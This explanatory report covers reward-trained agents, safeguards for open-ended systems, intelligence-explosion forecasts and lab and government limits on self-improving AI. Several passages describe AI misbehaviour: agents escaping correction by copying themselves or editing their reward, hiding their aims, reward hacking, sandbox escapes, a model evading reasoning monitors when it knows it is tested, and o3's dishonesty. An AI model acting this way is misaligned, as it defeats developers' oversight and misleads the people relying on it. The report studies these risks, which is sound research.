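Here the agent moves from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ and receives the reward $r$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The reward arrives only after the move, so when the agent considers something it has never tried, it has to rely on an estimate it learned elsewhere, which may be badly wrong. Researchers call the resulting failure goal misgeneralization.

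When an agent makes a mistake, the reward usually corrects its estimate and little harm results. But if the agent's plan is to copy itself to an outside computer or edit its own reward function, the correction comes too late.

Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug. Their brain's reward system would rate the drug highly, but they judge taking it by their present values and decline. Some people with an addiction take medicine that blocks the drug's effect, which amounts to editing their own reward. This is wise from the person's point of view, but a programmer who relied on reward to control an agent would see the same behavior in the agent as a loss of control.

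This argument applies less directly to the many current language models trained with GRPO, because that method, described earlier, doesn't use a separate value network. These models can still learn the wrong goal, but not in exactly this way.

### When trial and error stops working

Reinforcement learning already produces useful agents despite these problems, because developers catch failures and fix them. In the racing game *Coast Runners*, an agent earned points by driving its boat in circles instead of finishing the race. Its developers could switch it off, change the reward or the course, and train it again. Byrnes expects this method to keep working for a while and to make its users a lot of money.

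He expects it to fail once an agent can plan how to avoid being corrected. A capable agent that expected developers to change its goal would prepare for that, just as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch. It might behave well until it had copied itself somewhere the developers couldn't reach.

Developers might see warnings first, such as a clumsy attempt at concealment. Byrnes fears they would train the agent until the warnings stopped, and take that as success. Such training could hide a problem even if the agent planned no deception, as in the Google run where a penalty hid a model's reward hacking instead of reducing it. It can therefore mislead developers well before agents are as capable as Byrnes imagines.

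He considers making rewards short-term, for example by asking the agent to improve someone's fitness over the next hour. This would give the agent less reason to seize power, but it would also remove its ability to plan for the long term, which is one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's proposal.

Byrnes has no solution of his own. He thinks one probably exists, because some people manage to be both highly capable and kind.

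### How capable does the agent have to be?

Much of the dispute depends on how capable the agent is. Silver and Sutton's method of correction needs an agent that can read people well enough to notice their distress but still gets good feedback most easily by helping them. These conditions are hard to meet together, since an agent that understands what upsets people also knows a good deal about how to flatter or mislead them. Manipulation is difficult for a weak agent, and people soon notice it. Silver and Sutton give no reason to think this would hold for the superhuman agents they hope for.

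They also assume that feedback arrives before the damage is done. People would notice the paperclips piling up, but a user might be satisfied for ten years with a health assistant whose advice was slowly harming their heart. This could happen even with an agent no more capable than today's.

Some steps in Byrnes's argument require a much stronger agent than others. In his examples, an agent needs very little skill to cheat a step counter, but forcing a user to exercise on pain of death takes enough power to overcome everyone who would intervene. His claim that debugging fails catastrophically requires an agent that can foresee correction, hide its aims and escape control before developers catch an earlier, clumsier version. Developers may have many chances to learn from failed attempts if these abilities appear gradually, but few if the abilities appear together or if developers only suppress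 the warning signs.

Silver's plan to observe agents in simulations would reveal an openly cruel agent, but it would work poorly on one that can recognize the simulation and adjust its behavior.

### Do developers have to solve reward hacking anyway?

A commenter on Byrnes's post made a more hopeful argument. AlphaZero could become superhuman because its games left almost no room for reward hacking. An agent trained on research would learn to write papers that looked good but were wrong, and its progress would stall. Companies would therefore have to solve reward hacking to build highly capable agents, and the solution would also help with alignment.

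Byrnes replied that companies only need to recognize success eventually. Someone could promise an agent a reward for earning $1 billion, and press the reward button only after the money was in the bank and they had checked how the agent got it. The agent would have to learn from very rare rewards, but Byrnes expects that any truly general AI could. The scheme would make money until the agent was capable of seizing the button. It wouldn't work for alignment research, he argued, because experts can't agree on which arguments are right, so the agent would learn to be convincing instead of correct. The reader objected that waiting for people to check the results would lose most of the value of automation.

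Evidence since then counts against the strong version of the reader's argument. AI capabilities have risen quickly, yet OpenAI found in 2026 that its training was still rewarding agents for breaking into parts of their environments. Developers evidently got this far without solving reward hacking, but they had to keep it under control, which is partly why Anthropic froze changes to its training environments. This supports a weaker version of the argument, in which reward hacking slows progress and gives companies a commercial reason to reduce it.

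Byrnes was too optimistic about the short term. He called the dishonesty of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, a minor problem that companies would fix "in the very near future" without needing new ideas. Companies were still dealing with related behavior more than a year later. But trial and error still produces improvements, such as the drop in sandbox escape attempts from Claude Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1.

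Good test results are becoming harder to interpret. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds that developers keep getting better at handling everyday safety problems, but that Google's new model is much more aware of being tested than its predecessor. The model can also often evade monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, though this makes it worse at hard tasks. In one passage of reasoning, it rejected a hack because it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". That was the right decision, but the model would have less reason to make it if it thought nobody would find out.

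All these models were first trained on human text, so they are poor evidence about an agent trained without any. Byrnes expects the worst outcomes from such agents.

### Control and creativity

Silver and Sutton's scheme at least starts with a goal that a user has chosen. An open-ended system may have no such goal. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish three things that can come apart in such a system:

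- **The ideal objective** is what the designers hope to get, such as a useful and harmless general AI.
- **The explicit incentives** are what the search actually selects for, such as novelty or survival.
- **The agent incentives** are what the resulting agents pursue.

In ordinary training, designers try to reward exactly what they want, such as accuracy in a classifier. In open-ended search, the incentive is closer to a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something good. Evolution, for example, selected for survival and reproduction, and human intelligence was one of many results. Another was hunger, which served our ancestors well but now contributes to obesity.

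Ecoffet and colleagues point out that this gap between incentives and results isn't always bad. People use birth control, make art and care about justice because they don't devote themselves to reproduction. Designers might therefore want their agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them, which would conflict with most alignment research, since it tries to keep an agent's goals tied to what its designers specified. But the human example is only partly reassuring, because people approve of how human values turned out by judging them with those same values. An agent that outgrew its incentives might also approve of the result, whether or not people did.

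Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the tension with two imagined societies. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what they study and share, and progress suffers. Nobody knows how to design a system that gets the benefits of the first without its dangers.

Biology has examples of both success and failure. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia damaged wildlife without controlling the pest they were meant to eat. The foxes are the more hopeful case, but the breeders decided which animals reproduced, and the foxes couldn't pretend to be tame to get selected.

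Ecoffet and colleagues make few firm recommendations. They suggest stopping an open-ended search partway, running several copies from that point with different random choices, and measuring how far the results diverge. Another test would be whether a search can find a list of desired behaviors without ever discovering a list of forbidden ones. Commenters on *Alignment Newsletter #115*, which summarized the paper, suggested that open-ended search makes familiar alignment problems harder but doesn't create new kinds. That seems right for reward hacking and misgeneralization, but less so when nobody has stated a goal, because there is no intended result to compare the agent's behavior with.

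### Which safeguards survive when a system sets its own goals?

In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025), Sheth, Wehner and colleagues agree with Hughes and colleagues that people can't check in advance what an open-ended system will produce. For example, a system that makes scientific discoveries might produce the recipe for a dangerous virus.

A spectator who can't predict AlphaZero's next chess move still knows that it will be legal and that AlphaZero will probably win. Similarly, people may be able to guarantee limits on what a system can do without knowing what it will invent.

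Sheth and colleagues argue that no open-ended system can have safety, speed and novelty at once. They say drug developers should accept slower and less novel results, while game developers can take more risks. They don't prove that this trade-off is unavoidable, but it is plausible wherever people have to check the results. Their proposed safeguards include human and automated oversight, limits on exploration, adaptive alignment methods and repeated safety tests. Some of these would work much better than others if the system generated its own goals and tasks.

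**Limits on access and action** are the safeguards most likely to keep working, because they don't depend on what the system is trying to do. A sandbox with no route to the internet restricts an agent equally whether people or another agent wrote its task. Sheth and colleagues also recommend fixed rules that the system must never break, and note that it can still explore within them. Rules can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of, and an agent may find a hole in the sandbox, as OpenAI's agents did. Isolation also conflicts with Silver and Sutton's wish for agents to learn by acting in the world.

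**Limits on novelty** work only by making the system less open-ended. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of behavior known to be safe. If that safe starting point never moves, the system will eventually have little new left to find. If it moves with each accepted step, 100 steps of 0.1 can take the system as far as 10 from where it began. A fixed outer boundary would prevent this drift, but people would have to decide where to put it.

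**Human review** remains possible if people are willing to slow the system to a pace they can follow. Sheth and colleagues propose a complexity budget, which would limit how complicated new products can be. They also propose layers of oversight, in which a lightweight monitor checks everything and passes suspicious cases upwards. Suppose a system writes 10,000 tasks a day, 20 of them are dangerous, and the monitor catches 95% of those. One dangerous task a day still gets through, and in a closed loop it can influence the tasks that follow.

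**User feedback** loses much of its meaning when a system invents its own goal. In the fitness example, the user can compare the agent's advice with their own goal. With an invented goal, people can still object to the results, but they have no original request to check them against. Their feedback then serves more to reject results than to guide the system, and it is useful only if they notice the problem in time.

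**Tests and overseers that change with the system** are the least dependable on their own. Fixed safety tests go out of date as the system acquires new goals, so Sheth and colleagues suggest tests that become harder and an overseer AI that evolves with the system. Some adaptation is probably unavoidable. But if the agent and overseer learn in the same loop, they may drift in the same direction, and the overseer may become easier to satisfy without anyone noticing. Developers would need to keep some checks outside the loop, where neither the agent nor its overseer can change them.

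## How fast could such loops raise AI capability?

Most safeguards require time for people to review results, update tests and respond to failures. The faster a loop improves the AI inside it, the less time they have. The extreme case is a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating even though the number of chips and human researchers stays the same.

### When does improvement speed itself up?

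Forecasters borrow a model from the economics of research. Better AI does more research, which produces better AI. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. Let $A$ be software efficiency, meaning how much research a fixed stock of chips can do, and let $C$ be all the research done so far. The model assumes

$$A \propto C^{\,r}$$

so each doubling of total research effort brings $r$ doublings of efficiency.

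Now suppose AI does all the research. Each time efficiency doubles, the AI researchers work twice as fast, but the next doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the last one. If the $n$th doubling takes a time $T_n$, then

$$T_{n+1} = T_n \times \frac{2^{1/r}}{2}$$

The time shrinks if $r$ is above 1 and grows if $r$ is below 1. If the first doubling takes 12 months (a number invented for illustration), the later ones go like this:

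| $r$ | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for the fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes twice as long | 16 years |
| 0.8 | Takes 19% longer | 24 months |
| 1 | Takes the same time | 12 months |
| 1.2 | Takes 11% less time | 7.6 months |
| 1.9 | Takes 28% less time | 3.2 months |

With $r$ below 1, automating research still gives a boost, but the boost fades.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that at these values, if there were no other bottleneck, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. But the timing is very sensitive to $r$. In the simple model above, with a first doubling of six months,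 a tenfold rise takes about a year and a half if $r$ is 1.9 but about four years if it is 1.2.

### How large is r?

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects the published estimates and adds his own:

| Basis of the estimate | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
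| Computer vision, second study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli's own estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes 1, so we can't tell from the data whether progress would accelerate or fade.

Tadepalli, for example, estimates $r$ by dividing the yearly growth of efficiency by the yearly growth of research staff, both on a logarithmic scale, and gets 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07. Both inputs are uncertain. His plausible range for staff growth alone would give results anywhere from 0.80 to 1.44. Estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten between sources, and the one he relies on most is inferred from the prices of a small number of openly available models. The value of $r$ could also change as researchers use up the easier ideas.

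He also argues that an explosion requires AI to become more efficient at the tasks it can already do and to take over the tasks people still do, both fast enough. If AI only gets faster at its current tasks, the remaining human tasks limit overall progress. The same chips have to cover more work if AI can attempt every task but doesn't become more efficient.

Tadepalli measures the spread of AI to new tasks using METR's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do before, although this estimate relies on the lengths of only 96 test tasks. On this measure, progress is easily fast enough, with a return of 3.45 against a required 1.

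When Tadepalli drew all the uncertain numbers at random 200,000 times, 49% of the draws produced an explosion. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. The draws are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on efficiency growth. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

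### Chips for experiments

Tadepalli's model includes only the chips that run the AI researchers. These researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and a million of them could end up waiting for chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily research labor can replace chips, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. The result depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, extra labor can hardly replace chips at all, and better AI researchers alone may not be enough for explosive progress. Otherwise, labor can replace chips much more easily.

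Chan and colleagues consider the question open. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and AI researchers might get better at this. This uncertainty also affects $r$. Companies added chips as well as staff during the years these estimates cover, so dividing by staff growth alone probably overstates labor's contribution.

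### Waiting for the world

A loop that acts in a real environment has to wait for results. Suppose each cycle takes ten days, with six days of waiting for an experiment and four days of design and analysis. If AI makes the four days of thinking 100 times faster, the cycle still takes 6.04 days, and the speed-up is

$$\frac{10}{6 + 4/100} = \frac{10}{6.04} \approx 1.7$$

Even instant thinking couldn't bring the cycle below six days. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

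Silver and Sutton have this in mind when they write that dependence on physical experience may act as a "natural brake" on self-improvement. The brake is weak in a sandbox that returns results in minutes and strong in a laboratory like GPT-5's, where each round took about a month. It would therefore mostly slow the kind of loop that Silver and Sutton recommend.

An agent can also learn more from each cycle. If better experiments halved the number of cycles needed, the speed-up in the example would rise from 1.7 to 3.3. Running experiments in parallel also helps, as it did for ENPIRE's robots, though with some loss of efficiency.

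Training time also limits how fast AI research can go. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If the research before it also takes three months, making that research 100 times faster cuts the total by only about half. Developers can partly avoid this wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, and more efficient training would shorten it, but nobody knows how much either can help.

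For growth to run away completely, the cycles must shorten quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. According to an article by Forethought, a research organization, this happens if each cycle takes half as long as the one before, but not if the tenth takes a tenth as long as the first and the hundredth takes a hundredth as long. Any fixed minimum cycle length, such as six days, rules out runaway growth in this mathematical sense. Progress could still be very fast, because 60 cycles a year could bring large gains.

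### What Anthropic reports about its own research

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code without measuring their value.

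Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimates what the figure implies. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, eight times as much code makes them about $8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$ times as productive. If AI also uses nearly twice as many lines for the same job, the gain is about 2. Research needs chips as well as people, and with one common assumption about their relative importance, a 2.8-fold gain for researchers speeds up research as a whole by only

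$$2.8^{0.55} \approx 1.8$$

Kwa's colleagues disagree with some of his assumptions, but the calculation shows how output can rise eightfold while progress less than doubles.

Anthropic's most ambitious example is a research project that its agents ran in April to find out how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The question matters because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The score's floor is what the weak supervisor achieves alone, and its ceiling is what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, a method that reached 70 would recover half the gap.

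Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the ideas, designed the experiments and shared their findings with one another, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The project is strong evidence that agents can search for a better score without step-by-step help. But the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, so the 97% doesn't mean the problem is nearly solved.

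Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction and asked Claude what it would have done instead. A second copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

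Anthropic has also run into Amdahl's law, as human review became a bottleneck when Claude wrote more code. The company now has Claude review every change as well, which reduces both the delay and human oversight. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

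### METR's assessment

Lines of code and hours saved don't show how quickly the models themselves are improving. To find out, a small METR team studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined test scores for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

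The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is the doubling mentioned earlier, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

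The estimate is less stable than that interval suggests. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to train on.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, but outsiders can't check that figure because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that this makes the work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show competitors how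 to go faster. Not helping competitors speed up is a reasonable safety aim, but it also benefits Anthropic.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli disputes the 80% figure. Chips for experiments are separate from chips for the final training run, and a company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to buy more experiment chips. In his model, quadrupling both research labor and experiment chips would quadruple progress, while quadrupling labor alone would multiply it by only $4^{0.55} \approx 2.1$. He puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. His argument relies on what Anthropic had an incentive to do. METR saw data on what Anthropic did, but can't publish the part that would settle the disagreement.

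Staff report a much larger effect. METR's informal polls found that users of Anthropic's best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. There are good reasons to discount this figure. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and Kwa recalls an experiment in which programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considered even a fourfold gain from an earlier model very unlikely, meaning a gain as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings.

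Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks doubling the overall pace of AI progress could plausibly take about ten times as much research labor. She works for METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so software may have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software progress depends in turn on labor and on chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor must rise by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Sustaining the faster pace takes still more labor, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner.

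Cotra's calculation assumes the doubling, so it can't confirm it. If she is right, limits on chips and the difficulty of finding new ideas already cancel out most of the benefit of faster researchers. METR nevertheless saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, though it changed its mind several times as it received more information.

Evidence from other companies looks less dramatic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in everyday research than benchmarks suggest. The length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. METR and Naam could both be right, since AI can improve quickly on clear tasks and slowly on messy ones.

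### The Goodhart Singularity

That difference between clear and messy tasks is central to Tom Reed's argument in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but denies that this would quickly make AI superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed thinks AIs doing research while confined to a data center would keep raising test scores without becoming much better at most tasks outside it.

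Reed reasons that AI systems get good at what they can practice, and that AI companies lack the material to practice most things. Programming is an exception because the internet holds a huge amount of actual code. For most other work, it holds only descriptions and advice. Claude, for example, can write well about strategy in the board game Dominion without being very good at the game. Nobody has a large record of every step in negotiating a treaty or choosing a drone design that works in a war. He concludes that the necessary data will come only from using AI throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

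One reply is that skills transfer, as they clearly did when Absolute Zero trained only on code and improved most at mathematics. But most of the transfer in these experiments has been between tasks with checkable answers, and SPADE improved mainly at puzzles like its training games. Reed adds that companies still buy training environments one narrow skill at a time, which they would hardly need to do if training generalized well. This is only weak evidence, because buying practice for a valuable skill may be worthwhile even if training on other skills would have partly taught it.

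Better learning efficiency is a more serious challenge. Reed answers that an efficient learner gains nothing from data that doesn't exist. But a person starting an unfamiliar job also has no data about it and usually becomes useful within months. An AI that learned as quickly would still need to be used in the real world, as Reed says, but perhaps only briefly. Thousands of copies could also share what each had learned. Reed doubts that isolated researchers could develop such a learner, since they would have no varied set of real problems to test it on. But AI companies aren't isolated. Cursor already trains on its users' reactions, so developers are getting the real-world data Reed considers essential while they automate their research.

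Simulation could replace some of the missing practice. Reed objects that researchers can't tell whether a simulation teaches the right skill unless they can check it against reality. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept, even though checking is comparatively easy in programming. He also argues, more speculatively, that some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, customers don't yet know how they will respond to a new product. This argument works well for markets and politics but is much weaker for engineering problems whose physics is well understood, where a simulator needs only occasional correction.

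An isolated loop can make progress in mathematics when proofs are easy to check. A system with a reliable proof checker can practice on new problems indefinitely without a customer or a laboratory. Rodriguez mentions in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that AI helped settle a problem in 2026 that had been open for 87 years. This is consistent with Reed's view, which is that progress will be rapid wherever the whole task can take place in text and a program can check the result. METR's finding is also consistent with his view because it concerns well-specified tasks.

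Reed's conclusion would be only partly reassuring, because breaking into computers is another skill that agents can practice and check inside a data center. An isolated loop could therefore produce agents that are dangerous without being good at everything. Chan and colleagues also think AI could become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, and they think this would give society more time to respond.

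### Forecasts and how to tell them apart

Forecasts made in 2026 range from a few months to no date. On May 4, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at 60%, according to Futunn, an investors' website. Mowshowitz cites a projection by Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, that extends Anthropic's internal data on the share of its research done by AI.

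| Made in | By | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Jack Clark | 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 |
| May 2026 | Reed | Automated AI research will not rapidly lead to general superintelligence |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | AI could do tasks that take a person weeks in 2027, if the trend holds |
| September 2026 | Chan and colleagues | AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, on tentative extrapolations |
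| Late 2026 | Benjamin Todd | Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year |
| November 2026 | Cotra | Superintelligence within a year, on a naive extrapolation |

These forecasts don't all describe the same event. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor without people, which could happen without any acceleration if $r$ were below 1. Todd's date is for automating research and Cotra's is for what might follow, while Reed disputes that the first would lead to the second. OpenAI plans to build an AI researcher by March 2028, but that target gives little indication of how fast progress would be afterwards.

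Recent forecasts have been both too low and too high. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's central estimate. Naam finds that AI's performance on everyday research falls increasingly short of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid self-improvement, but Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's acceleration is several months ahead of it.

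The most informative evidence would be how the pace of progress changes after it doubles. If the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, progress should keep accelerating even when the growth of computing power does not. If $r$ is below 1 or chips for experiments are the limit, the pace should level off or fall back. Outsiders could distinguish these cases only if companies published how much computing power they use for experiments, since progress from a large purchase of chips could look like self-improvement. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring such reports. A company could test directly whether computing power is the limit by giving similar research teams different amounts of it and comparing their progress.

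Testing Reed's claim would take a different experiment, in which a company tested several generations of models, each before its release, on work for which it had built no training environments. It could have them run a small business for six months, for example, and judge them by the results. If the models improved at this work as quickly as they did on benchmarks, faster AI research would be producing general ability and Reed would be wrong. He would be right if only the benchmark scores rose at first, and the other skills caught up after customers had used the models for that kind of work.

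## What limits have laboratories and governments set on self-improving AI?

As of early December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union limits how fast AI may improve AI, or how much of that work a company may delegate to AI. The laws that apply mostly require developers to assess and report risks. Companies have set more specific limits for themselves, but they can change them, and the strictest limits are still only proposals.

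| Status | Measure | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | EU AI Act | Makes developers of the most capable general models assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| Binding | California's SB 53 | Makes large developers publish and follow a safety framework, and report on risks from models they use internally |
| Voluntary | Company safety frameworks | Set thresholds for automated AI research |
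| Voluntary | Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait | Slow one company's next models |
| Proposed | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Would keep a much stronger new model from working on its successors at first |
| Proposed | Bans on superintelligence or unapproved self-improvement | Would stop some development altogether |

SB 53 makes some company promises enforceable, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its published framework. But the developer writes that framework itself. Anthropic also addresses such laws in separate compliance documents, so the promises in its main safety policy don't automatically become legal duties.

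### Where three companies draw the line

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated AI research, which is reached if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also reached if AI progress runs at twice the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much to research. For this second condition, automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

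If a normal year brings three times as much training compute and three times as much efficiency, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double pace is worth two normal years, so it brings

$$(3 \times 3)^2 = 81$$

times as much. In July, Anthropic clarified that it wouldn't count the threshold as met if AI were only making up for a slowdown from other causes. AI could therefore do a large share of the research without triggering the second test, as long as overall progress stayed steady.

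Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. Acting on a forecast makes sense, since benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But Anthropic hasn't published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check the decision.

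Anthropic may continue development after crossing the line, but it plans to log all critical AI development and search the logs for threats, test its models' alignment systematically, pursue ambitious security research, and have an outside expert review its risk reports. It promises to delay development only if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures and it needs to catch up with them. Until February 2026, its policy required adequate safeguards regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic dropped this requirement because it feared that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. That danger is real, but every company can use it to justify continuing.

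OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use different tests. The table compares Anthropic's policy with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Models that could replace its research staff, or progress at double pace because of AI | "High": like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": a superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | Progress substantially faster than in the past because of AI, or AI that can replace any team working on AI at similar cost |
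| Consequence | More monitoring, security, testing and outside review | High: stronger security. Critical: development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a written safety argument before release or large-scale internal use |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case rests heavily on rivals' risks | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal safety group | Google's own governance bodies |

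Anthropic sets its threshold at a factor of two and OpenAI sets its Critical level at a factor of five, so the same acceleration could cross Anthropic's threshold and remain far below OpenAI's. Google DeepMind uses the word "substantially" without giving a number. OpenAI has the clearest duty to stop, but only until it has decided what safeguards would be enough. A Critical rating also does not necessarily prevent a model's release. *Path to Astra* announced that OpenAI's Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, a separate category, and described the stronger safeguards the company would use for release.

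### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced steps that the company's policy didn't require. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

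Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The company has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. But smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei admits that this will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

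The 14-day wait applies more directly to self-improvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it during that period for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. People would then have time to study a new model before it helped build the next one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa* notes that Amodei presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

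Amodei's main reason is that AI may soon be able to build its successor without human help, and he thinks it would be dangerous for any company to allow this. He thinks a full pause would be neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

Outsiders can't easily confirm that Anthropic has slowed down because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. It also found that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. The earlier disclosure makes the delay more likely to be real, since false statements to investors carry legal penalties, but it also means the delay wasn't a new sacrifice in November.

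### Why six weeks might buy only three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that the estimate assumes research and development continue during the delay, so pretraining that starts in January can use whatever researchers have learned since November. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect, so the estimate is better evidence that the effect is small than of its exact size.

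A waiting period causes more delay in this model because it would apply repeatedly. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are all medians of wide distributions.

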